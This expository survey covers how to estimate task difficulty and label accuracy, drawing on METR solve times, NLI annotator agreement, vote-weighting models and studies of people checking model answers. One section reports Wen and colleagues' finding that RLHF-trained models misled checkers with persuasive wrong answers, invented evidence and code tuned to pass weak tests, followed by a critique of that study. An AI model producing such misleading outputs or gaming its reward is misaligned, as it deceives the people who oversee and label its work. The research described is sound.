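Yaneva and colleagues suggest that the examinees were too similar. Most of them got most questions right, which leaves little variation to predict. They think the methods might perform differently on tests for schoolchildren, whose abilities vary more. Results on a broader test are somewhat better. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admissions test, each marked easy, medium or hard. The most accurate method, a small language model trained on questions with known levels, put 63% of the test questions in the right category. GPT-4.1 reached 62% with no examples, compared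 with about a third for random guessing.

More capable models were worse at this. GPT-5.4 judged 57% of the hard questions to be easy and another 38% to be medium. GPT-5 classified no questions as hard. Wang and colleagues suggest a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that answers everything easily fails to predict what students will struggle with. Telling GPT-5 to respond as a weak student helped it identify some of the hard questions, but such instructions had mixed effects across models.

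For choosing an easy set, the direction of these mistakes matters more than overall accuracy. The questions GPT-5.4 labelled easy include more than half of the hard questions and 92% of the medium ones. GPT-4.1 labelled only 5% of the hard questions and 7% of the medium ones easy. The published percentages imply that about 84% of the questions it labelled easy were easy, although it missed nearly half of the easy questions. Its set is therefore smaller but much cleaner, and costs very little to produce. This result may not be robust, because it comes from the best of many set-ups, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 62% to 54% when the setting that controls randomness was raised from 0 to 1.

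### Response times on medical questions

The American questions also come with response times, so the two proxies can be compared on the same material. The response time is the average number of seconds that examinees spent on a question, including return visits. The average includes everyone who attempted the question, whether or not they got it right.

Harder questions tend to take longer, but Tack, Buseyne and colleagues (2024) note in *ITEC at BEA 2024 Shared Task* that the relation is not strictly linear. In the competition, the best prediction of response time reduced the squared error by about 43% relative to the baseline, compared with 8% for difficulty. A simple system that ranked first at predicting response time ranked only thirteenth at predicting difficulty. If time were just another measure of difficulty, a system that predicted one well should also have predicted the other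 well.

Reading probably accounts for much of the predictable part of response time. Tack and colleagues found that the length of the question, whether it included an image, and which stage of the examination it came from all influenced their predictions. Examinees spent an average of 88 seconds on one of their example questions, which describes a 65-year-old woman whose high blood pressure persists despite treatment. The question has roughly 110 words, so reading it once might take half a minute. A two-sentence question with the same medical content would take less time but would not necessarily be easier.

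Examinees have 45 to 60 minutes for each block of questions, so extra time on one question leaves less for the others. Someone who has no idea of the answer may guess after 20 seconds and move on. A few very hard questions could therefore have short response times, which would weaken the link between time and difficulty among the hardest questions, where labels are least reliable.

Response times still contain some information about difficulty. Yaneva and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding response times during training improved predictions of difficulty, although difficulty did not help to predict response time.

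### Timing people on software tasks

Solve times matter more for long tasks, where an hour of extra work is a large part of the cost of a label. The best-known collection of solve times comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR timed people on tasks that take from one second to 30 hours. Choosing which of four files is a shell script takes 3 seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes 8 hours.

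The people were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the solve time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. This mean averages times on a logarithmic scale, so a single very slow attempt has less influence. Seven research-engineering tasks have a fixed time of eight hours, and researchers estimated the time for 21 other tasks.

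In these records, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) on tasks of up to 30 seconds, and in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) on longer tasks. At first sight, this is strong evidence that label accuracy falls as solve time rises.

It is weaker than it looks. The short tasks are single steps, while success on the longer ones often means reaching a target score. A reader's review with the same title as the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, adds that people could fail by giving up, submitting a wrong answer, or running out of time after eight hours. They earned extra pay for speed or success, but perhaps not enough. The online post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* says that METR itself plays down the human success rates because participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks.

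The post argues for using these success rates anyway, by finding the task length at which a model and people succeed equally often. That length depends heavily on how well people would do if they tried harder. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which discusses the same analysis, gives a length of only 35.9 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 if better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks. A cutoff for human labels based on the same data would be similarly sensitive to assumptions about motivation.

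How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own software and compared their times with those of the software's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. An issue that a maintainer fixes in 20 minutes could therefore take a contractor between 100 minutes and six hours. With a one-hour cutoff, the issue would count as easy only if a maintainer were timed. Most of the gap presumably comes from the maintainers' knowledge of the code, since both groups can program.

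There is very little human data on the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged collection of 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more. Only 5 of those have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. The update also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks. An estimated time may be good enough for plotting a trend over several years, but it doesn't show how many people would have got the task right.

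Human time tracks difficulty for models well across the whole collection. A straight-line fit of the models' average success rate against the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation. The very wide range of task lengths strengthens this relationship, as it did with additions of one-digit and 100-digit numbers. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks with the same human time still vary widely in difficulty for models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) mentions a possible refinement that would let a task's difficulty for models differ from its human time, and judges it relatively unlikely to move the results beyond their margins of error.

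### What successful attempts leave out

Using only successful attempts makes sense for measuring how long a task takes when someone does it properly, but it's a poor way to decide which tasks people label reliably. On the longer tasks, 272 of the 558 attempts failed, and the solve times exclude all of these failures.

Suppose ten people attempt a task with a hidden trap. Nine miss the trap and submit a wrong answer after five minutes, and one solves the task in ten minutes. The recorded solve time is ten minutes, the same as for a task that all ten people solve in ten minutes. A cutoff based on solve time would treat the two tasks identically, even though labels would be 10% accurate for the first and 100% accurate for the second.

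A time limit causes a different distortion. Take a task that everyone would eventually get right, with a median time of six hours, where about two thirds of people are within a factor of two of the median. If times are spread evenly around the median on a logarithmic scale, in a bell curve, an eight-hour limit has these effects:

| | Without a limit | With an eight-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who succeed | 100% | 66% |
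| Geometric mean time of those who succeed | 6 hours | 4.1 hours |

The task now looks shorter and harder to label reliably than it is. If people who run out of time must submit whatever they have, a third of the labels will be unfinished work, much of it wrong. A longer deadline would fix this without requiring more expert labelers, but people would still fall for the trap however long they had.

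### Solve time as a guide to label accuracy

Some long tasks are tedious but carry little risk of a wrong final answer. One METR task, which takes 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, given examples of the correct output. A careful programmer can test the script on those examples, so mistakes take time to fix but many of them don't end up in the final answer.

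A short task may offer no such protection. A price that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends up 1% lower than it started, but someone answering within seconds could easily say it is unchanged. A ten-minute cutoff would keep this question and discard the script, even though the script's label is probably more accurate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that reliable human measurements are harder to get for very short tasks. It says that finding the length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would require many of these tasks, and that the result would be sensitive to broken ones. A developer looking for tasks that people get right 99% of the time would have the same problems.

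Solve time would be much more useful with a record of how each failed attempt ended. Someone who gives up produces no label, which wastes money but doesn't contaminate the training data, whereas someone who confidently submits a wrong answer adds a false label. Given METR's 51% solve rate on the longer tasks, the accuracy of the submitted answers could be anywhere from 51%, if all 272 failures were wrong answers, to 100%, if they were all people who gave up or ran out of time without submitting anything.

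## Language inference: agreement among annotators

Solve rates and METR's solve times require someone to decide which attempts succeeded. Annotator agreement requires only that several people label the same tasks, so a developer can measure it without reference answers. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that annotation would be unnecessary if correct answers were available for every item.

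Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and its reference labels depend heavily on agreement among annotators. "Tony caused the bending" follows from "Tony bent the rod", so the label for that pair is "entailment". The label is "contradiction" if the second sentence must be false when the first is true, and "neutral" if the first leaves the second open. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, note that NLI research relies on an informal definition, under which a sentence follows if a typical reader would infer that it is most likely true. Such an answer can't be looked up, so two large NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI, use the majority of five labels as the reference answer for their test items.

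### Disagreement that remains with many annotators

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement is only noise, in which case ratings would cluster around a single answer as more people gave them. They used 500 sentence pairs from five datasets, with 50 online raters per pair. Raters moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true", using the middle for sentences that could be true or false. After removing unreliable raters and pairs with too few ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

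They then fitted two statistical models to the ratings for each pair. The first was a single bell curve, which suits a pair with one right answer and some noise around it. A harder pair would have a wider curve. The second model could combine several bell curves. One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of them a second curve had more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra curves generally helped to predict ratings left out of the fit. In one such pair, raters seem to disagree about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

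The 20% figure may be somewhat high. Because a slider has fixed ends, ratings can pile up at one end with a long tail, and fitting them could require two curves even if everyone read the sentences the same way.

Raters might also disagree only because a lone sentence lacks context. To check, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had people judge pairs of words such as "boating" and "picnicking" alone, within sentences, and with a full paragraph. Extra context didn't resolve the disagreement. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words alone to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs. Some of this may be fatigue, since paragraphs take more effort to read, but fatigue should widen a single curve without creating a second one. The advantage of fitting several curves to the ratings instead of one roughly doubled between words and sentences, which fatigue alone shouldn't cause. It barely changed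 between sentences and paragraphs, so the increase in variance there could be mostly noise.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. The SNLI and MNLI items are not typical, because the researchers chose those on which only three of the five original labels agreed. The rest come from αNLI, where people choose which of two events better explains how a story got from its beginning to its end.

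| | αNLI | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,532 | 1,514 | 1,599 |
| Original labels per item | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| New majority differs from the original label | 10.6% | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| Another 100 people give the same majority as the first 100 (sample of 200 items) | 97% | 94% | 86% |

The changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MNLI development set. These are minimum figures, since Nie and colleagues didn't relabel the items with higher agreement.

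Items with the same three-to-two split among five labelers can get very different results from a larger group. Three of the five original labelers said that a woman wearing headphones is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neutral". Another item asks whether someone gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety". It also had three original votes for entailment and two for neutral, and the new labels split 50 to 50.

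Five labels are too few to reliably distinguish items that divide people evenly from items on which most people agree. If people split evenly between two labels, five of them will be unanimous one time in 16. If 90% of people favour one label, at least one of five will dissent 41% of the time. A developer who keeps only unanimous items will admit some evenly split ones and discard many clear ones.

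### Ambiguity, difficulty and error

Nie and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different but plausible readings. They couldn't use agreement to check the quality of the labels, because they were studying disagreement. Instead, they tested annotators on items where more than 95% of 50 people had chosen the same label. Everyone first had to pass a five-item test. About one in ten later items was a hidden check, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75%. Average accuracy on the checks settled at around 92%.

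Slips at that rate can't turn a clear item into an even split, and random error doesn't easily explain why a second group of 100 people produced nearly the same distribution of labels. But both findings are compatible with the items being difficult. People who can't work out an answer may guess, and a trick question would probably mislead the second group as often as the first. The German medical students' wrong answers would presumably be just as reproducible, even though those questions have a correct answer.

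Asking annotators for their reasons gives better evidence. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators relabel 500 of the MNLI items and explain each label. The annotators later judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations supported its label. A label given for an invalid reason counts as an error, while different labels with valid reasons count as legitimate variation.

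Chew and colleagues compared these judgments with the consensus labels and found that the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on clear ones. Their fitted model implies error rates of roughly 6% on clear items and 35% on ambiguous ones. Two months later, annotators reviewed their own labels without being told whose labels they were, but they were less likely to reject those they had given to ambiguous items.

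The first result partly follows from the method, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. More generally, when the majority label is the reference answer, everyone who disagrees with it counts as wrong. On the parachute item, half of the labelers would count as wrong whatever the reference answer was. The second result is more informative, but people can keep a mistaken view for two months. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may also agree because they share a shortcut, such as relying too much on words that appear in both sentences.

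This method is also expensive. Zuo, Plank and Peng, in *EVADE*, object that two rounds of manual work cost a lot and may still miss plausible labels. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose a smaller test for tasks with ordered categories, such as scores. Two extra annotators with relevant expertise label a small sample without a time limit, and the researchers treat their remaining errors as a sign of ambiguity in the task. If these people have an error rate h and a language model has an error rate m, the share of the model's labels that are wrong because of the task is

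h × m / (h + m)

With both rates at 20%, this gives 10%, so the method attributes half of the model's errors to the task. The result would be the same whether the people and the model were wrong on the same items or on entirely different ones. Careful experts can also get a question wrong because it is hard, and this test would count their mistakes as ambiguity.

### Estimating skill, easiness and the answer together

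Counting votes treats every labeler and every item alike. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, developed a model for yes/no labels in which the chance of a correct label depends on the labeler's skill multiplied by the item's easiness:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−skill × easiness))

Easiness is always positive. Skill can be negative, for someone who has misunderstood the instructions and tends to give the opposite label.

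| Labeler's skill | Easiness 0.25 | Easiness 1 | Easiness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 44% | 27% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 68% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Annotator skill, item easiness and the true answers are all unknown, so Whitehill and colleagues estimate them in turns. They start with rough values for skill and easiness and calculate how probable each answer is for every item. Given those probabilities, they adjust the skill and easiness values to make the observed labels as likely as possible, and repeat both steps until the estimates settle. Wullschleger and colleagues later took a similar approach with item response models.

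Suppose one person with skill 3 answers "yes" to a question of easiness 1, and two people with skill 1 answer "no". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the log-odds of "yes" are

easiness × (3 − 1 − 1) = 1

This gives "yes" a probability of 73%, so the more skilled labeler's answer wins over the other two. At an easiness of 0.25, the probability falls to 56%. Changing the easiness makes the answer more or less certain but can't reverse it. Easiness affects which answer wins only through the skill estimates, which drop more when a labeler makes a mistake on an easy item than on a hard one.

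Allowing for easiness helped in a simulation where half of the items were hard. The model got 4.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 8.4% for an older method that estimates only skill and 11.2% for majority voting. The paper reports 25 good labelers for every bad one, but majority voting would have made almost no errors with that ratio, so there were probably 25 bad labelers for every good one.

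The results were less impressive in a test with real people. Online workers judged whether each of 160 photographs showed a smile of genuine enjoyment, which involves a muscle around the eyes. With about 22 labels per photograph, the model matched the judgment of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, and majority voting matched it on 72%. Answering "no" every time would have matched it on 64%. Either the experts made many mistakes, or the workers shared too many of the same errors for a weighted vote to correct.

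The model assumes that labels are independent once the true answer, the annotators' skills and the item's easiness are fixed, and shared errors break this assumption. The model also gives anyone with positive skill at least a 50% chance of being right on every item, however hard. Suppose nine out of ten otherwise capable people say that a price returns to its starting point after rising by 10% and then falling by 10%. The fitted model will probably treat their answer as correct, rate the question as easy, and lower the skill estimate of the one person who was right.

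Whitehill and colleagues' model lets users fix the answers to items whose true labels are already known. Fixing the answer here would prevent the wrong label, but the model has no easiness value for a question that capable people usually get wrong. The closest is a value near zero, which means everyone is guessing. The Rasch model can describe a question that capable people usually get wrong, but it normally needs reference answers.

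### From agreement to accuracy

A simple calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose two people answer yes/no questions independently, and each is right with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

With 90% accuracy, they agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the questions. If a developer knows only the agreement rate and assumes that people do better than guessing, the formula can be reversed:

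accuracy = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Suppose everyone gives the same wrong answer on 10% of the questions and the rest are as before. Agreement rises to 0.9 × 82% + 10% = 83.8%, while accuracy falls to 0.9 × 90% = 81%. In the last column of the table below, that 10% consists instead of ambiguous questions, on which people split evenly and either answer is acceptable.

| | Independent errors only | Same wrong answer on 10% | Ambiguity on 10% |
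|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 82% | 83.8% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy implied by the formula | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| Actual accuracy | 90% | 81% | 91% |
| Accuracy when both people agree | 98.8% | 87% | 98.9% |

The labels with the highest agreement are the least accurate, and correcting for chance doesn't help. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, Cohen's kappa, a widely used measure that subtracts the agreement expected from guessing, rises from 0.64 to 0.68 when the shared mistakes appear.

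When errors are independent, keeping only the questions on which both annotators agree cuts the error rate from 10% to about 1%. With the shared mistakes, 13% of the remaining labels are wrong. The filter removes most of the random errors but none of the shared ones, which make up more than nine in ten of the errors that remain.

### Agreement in current practice

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most of the interviewees who managed annotation tried to reach high agreement, although some acknowledged that this doesn't mean the labels are correct. They often felt that others would not accept their data without high agreement. There is no settled threshold for good agreement, and an earlier review found 22 published ways of calculating agreement.

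Raising agreement can make labels less useful. In one project, researchers marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts struggled to agree on how many times to count a remark spread over several interruptions. They switched to longer passages, expecting this to improve agreement. But a stereotype that came up five times in a passage could then count only once, even though repetition may affect a jury.

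Harvey and colleagues list five sources of annotation problems: annotators who don't follow the instructions, instructions that leave the answer open, items with too little information, personal values, and annotators from the wrong group, such as a language model in a survey of human preferences. The list doesn't clearly cover annotators who follow clear instructions and still get a hard question wrong. This omission matters for choosing an easy set, because low agreement can mean that a task is hard, ambiguous, or missing instructions.

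The right response depends on which of these causes is behind the disagreement. More time or expertise should increase agreement on a hard question, and clearer instructions should help with a badly specified one. If careful annotators still disagree and can each defend their answer, the question is probably ambiguous, and a single label would misrepresent it. A developer could try these changes on a small sample before discarding every item with low agreement.

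Errors are harder to find when annotators agree, because nothing looks wrong. Having people label the same items again after a delay would identify some random errors, but researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing that found only 56 reporting such a check. Someone with a firm misconception would also give the same wrong answer both times. Finding that error requires evidence from outside the group of annotators, such as a measurement, a proof or an expert who doesn't share the misconception.

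## Checking answers from language models: errors people accept

Many labels are judgments of answers written by a language model, and a plausible wrong answer can mislead several checkers in the same way. The most harmful error is false acceptance, where a checker accepts a wrong answer as correct. Researchers can measure how often this happens by using tasks with known answers.

Zhou and colleagues did so along a scale of difficulty. Their five tasks include the anagrams described earlier, and each task has its own proxy for difficulty.

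### Five tasks on one scale

| Task | Items | Difficulty proxy | Easier example (score) | Harder example (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 (35) | A 22-digit number plus a 20-digit one (99) |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Number of letters | Three letters (18) | Sixteen letters (97) |
| City locations | 2,341 | Inverse of the named city's popularity | The most populous city within 27 km of Toronto (92) | The most populous city within 39 km of Akil (over 99) |
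| Science | 1,544 | Human ratings of difficulty | The effect of shining a light through a diamond (37) | The missing reagents in a two-step chemical reaction (over 99) |
| Text transformations | 730 | Word counts combined with edit distance | Extracting the domain from an email address (39) | Listing a patient's prescribed drugs in alphabetical order (65) |

A carry happens when the digits in a column add up to ten or more. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, here the input into the correct output.

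As with the anagrams, each score is the failure rate that people expect from an average person. To obtain the scores, Zhou and colleagues surveyed people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They compared several possible proxies for each task and kept the one that best matched people's expectations. For science, they combined two existing sets of human ratings. They then converted each proxy into a score by fitting a logistic curve, which has the same shape as the Rasch model:

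expected failure = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × proxy)))

The article's three example additions have 1, 3 and 9 carries, and their scores fit this formula with a = −1.22 and b = 0.61. With these values, a sum with no carries scores 23 and a sum with two carries scores 50. But 58 + 67 has two carries, and hardly anyone would expect half of all people to get it wrong. A score of 50 suits the sums in the experiment better, because most of them contain long numbers, and two carries would typically mean that even the shorter number has about four digits.

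The scores are therefore better for ordering items within a task than for comparing tasks. For some tasks, they also leave little room at the easy end of the scale. If a question about Toronto scores 92, the city questions provide very little evidence about how people check easy geography.

### Where people caught the mistakes

In a separate survey, participants saw a model's output and judged it correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. An avoidant output is a refusal, an evasion or other text that doesn't answer the question. Zhou and colleagues plotted how often people accepted wrong answers at each level of difficulty and looked for ranges of difficulty where this was rare. They found one for easy additions and a wider one for anagrams. The other three tasks had no such range, even among their easiest items.

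Zhou and colleagues attribute the two exceptions to how easy these answers are to check. Anyone can check an anagram by matching its letters. Checking a sum means redoing it column by column, which is quick for five columns, but few people will do it for fifty.

There is no such procedure for city questions. One asks for the largest city less than 98 km from Altea, Spain. Valencia is much larger than Alicante but is about 100 km away, so a checker would need a map to reject it. The drug-list task contains everything a checker needs, but the patient's notes name seven drugs and he takes only three. A neat alphabetical list that wrongly includes metformin looks fine to anyone who doesn't reread the notes.

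People could tell which items were hard, and the models were wrong more often on those items, but people didn't reject more of the answers to them. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance on the models. The same pattern would appear if people rejected wrong answers to questions they could solve themselves and trusted the model on everything else. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the model is equally likely to be wrong on questions the checker can and can't solve.

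| | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers that are wrong | 10% | 40% | 90% |
| Questions the checker can solve | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| Answers the checker rejects | 9% | 16% | 9% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 1% | 29% | 89% |

The checker rejects the same share of answers on easy and hard questions, but the accepted answers are nearly all right on easy questions and nearly all wrong on hard ones. It is sensible to trust a model that you know is usually right, but the checker's labels then add no information on questions the checker can't solve.

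These results may not apply directly to other labeling projects. Most of the participants weren't experts, and a chemist would presumably catch errors in the reagent question that they missed. The difficulty scale, like the Rasch curves, is smooth because its formula is smooth, so it can't show whether people's expectations change abruptly at some point.

The models are also old, dating from 2020 to 2023. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are anecdotes about the models' answers and don't measure how well people check those answers.

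Even within that period, the models' failures became harder to spot. The early GPT models often produced text that didn't answer the question, which a checker is unlikely to mistake for a correct answer. By GPT-4, such outputs had almost disappeared, and plausible wrong answers had replaced many of them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training contributed to this, because it usually penalised answers that hedged or looked uncertain. If so, false acceptance could rise even when the questions and the checkers stay the same.

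### The same questions with more convincing answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people check answers from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If people tend to approve persuasive wrong answers, the reward model can learn to predict high ratings for them.

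The experiment used two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

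Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions from each task. Checkers saw each question only once, didn't know which version of the model had answered it, and earned more for correct verdicts. For the reading task, the experiment included two reward models, one based on earlier human judgments of the same kind of argument and one based on general preferences between chatbot responses.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
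|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False acceptance after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All wrong verdicts before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All wrong verdicts after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

People approved more of the models' answers after training, even though the answers were barely more accurate. The false acceptance figures cover only questions that both versions of a model answered wrongly, which holds the difficulty of the questions fixed. On these questions, people labeled many more of the wrong answers as correct when they came from the trained model.

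After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, 58.5% of the checkers' verdicts on its reading answers were wrong, which is worse than chance. The error rate rose for 71% of the individual checkers in that condition and for 90% of those in the programming task, so a few gullible checkers don't account for the result. People also put in no less effort, using the full three minutes on the reading questions with both versions of the model and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

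The time limit must have contributed to the high error rates. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Checkers had only three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The reference answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

The trained model's arguments were more internally consistent and used invented or selectively quoted evidence more effectively. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. Ashbach (2025), in *UC Irvine study finds mismatch between human perception and reliability*, reports that people were more confident in longer explanations even when the answers were no more accurate. People were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones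 when the wording reflected the model's own confidence, so restoring some of the hedging that training removes might help checkers.

In the programming task, the checkers' own tests misled them because the tests were too simple. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that checkers wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs, so a program can pass all of a checker's tests and still fail on most difficult inputs. One wrong program from the trained model passed every test a checker wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. If the checker had instead picked three official tests at random, a program this bad would have passed all three only about 2% of the time.

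The training reward made this outcome likely. Wen and colleagues lacked enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest official tests. This rule imitates the weakness they had observed in the pilot study, but it also approximates human judgment fairly well. Its verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the checkers' verdicts, which correlated at 0.63 with each other. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models to give correct answers, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

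### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that flaws in the training set-up may have caused much of the effect. They examined the code and found that the model received at most 482 tokens of each passage during training, usually too few to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

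Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they removed most of the passage again but kept the other changes, the model became much less accurate, but its accuracy still didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text matters, but it can't fully explain the original result.

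Wen and colleagues replied that cutting off long inputs is common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to read it. They mentioned neither choice in their original paper, although both affect its claim to study standard training. Chandna and colleagues' objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF would produce an effect of this size. Chandna and colleagues are less sceptical about the programming result. The set-up cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws accounted for most of the effect.

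Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human checks. Their criticism concerns how the models came to write misleading answers, and it doesn't undermine the finding that people accepted far more wrong answers from one version than from the other on the same questions. Label accuracy depends on which model wrote the answer as well as on the task. A false acceptance rate measured with one model could be badly out of date after the next round of training, even with the same questions and checkers.

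### Language models as checkers

*Variation in Verification* found a different pattern when language models did the checking. Fourteen open models and GPT-4o solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning, then judged one another's answers. A problem counted as hard if the models rarely solved it, so the study measured difficulty for models. For each problem, each checker judged up to eight answers from every model, half of them correct where possible.

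These checkers rejected more correct answers as problems got harder, but how often they rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend. By contrast, people in Zhou and colleagues' survey didn't become more inclined to reject answers as difficulty rose.

The difference may come from what checkers do when they can't solve the problem themselves. A person may trust the answer on the screen and accept it even though it's wrong, whereas a model often rejects a correct answer because it differs from the model's own faulty solution. For someone collecting training data, wrongly rejecting an answer is usually less harmful than wrongly accepting one, because it discards a good example without adding a false one.

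When correct answers are rare, most of the answers that even a strict checker accepts can be wrong. If only 10% of the answers to some very hard problems are right, and a checker accepts 10% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, about 82% of the accepted answers will be wrong. *Variation in Verification* doesn't show this effect because it used balanced samples, in which half of the answers were right wherever possible.

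How often wrong answers were caught also depended on which model wrote them. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models made more obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones often built a coherent solution on an early error.

Wrong reference answers might exaggerate this contrast. The comparison used only problems on which every model gave at least one answer marked wrong, and problems with faulty reference answers are especially likely to be included. When the reference is wrong, a strong model's "mistake" may be the true answer, and a checker would be right to accept it. This seems unlikely to explain the whole fall from 68% to 17%, but it could explain part of it.

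More capable checkers helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where checking accuracy rose steadily with the checker's own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%. On hard problems in the other two subjects, more capable checkers did no better than weaker ones. If the same holds for people, hiring somewhat better checkers would improve labels on tasks of medium difficulty and do little for the hardest tasks. This is only a guess, because the experiment included no human checkers.

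### When the model is usually right

People may catch a smaller share of a stronger model's errors and still end up with fewer false labels, because the model makes fewer errors. The table compares two hypothetical models. The checker accepts 90% of the right answers from both, but a much larger share of the stronger model's wrong answers.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 40% | 5% |
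| Wrong answers the checker accepts | 30% | 70% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 18% | 4% |
| Accuracy of the checker's verdicts | 82% | 87% |
| Accuracy of accepting every answer | 60% | 95% |

The labels get better even though the checker gets worse at finding mistakes. With the stronger model, however, the checker's verdicts are less accurate than simply accepting every answer. Checking still lowers the error rate among accepted answers from 5% to 4%, but about 86% of the answers the checker rejects are correct. Training a model on those rejections would mostly teach it to avoid correct answers.

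A rise in a checker's false acceptance rate to 70% is also hard to notice when wrong answers are so rare. A sample of 1,000 answers from the stronger model would contain only about 50 wrong ones, so the estimated rate would have a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. A developer could get a more precise estimate by checking many more answers or by planting known errors among them. The planted errors would need to resemble the model's own mistakes, though, because a checker who catches a program that crashes may still accept one that fails only on complicated inputs.

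## Expert benchmarks: audits of the official answers

The studies of human checkers all relied on reference answers. For the hardest benchmarks, experts write those answers and other experts review them, so they are some of the best labels people produce for very hard tasks. Since 2025, auditors have re-examined several of these benchmarks and found faults in a sixth to two fifths of the items. But these rates combine different kinds of fault, and the way developers choose hard items can inflate them.

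### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developed with more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days, and software checks the final answer. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). Second reviews of a random subsample found errors that needed correcting in about 1 in 20 problems.

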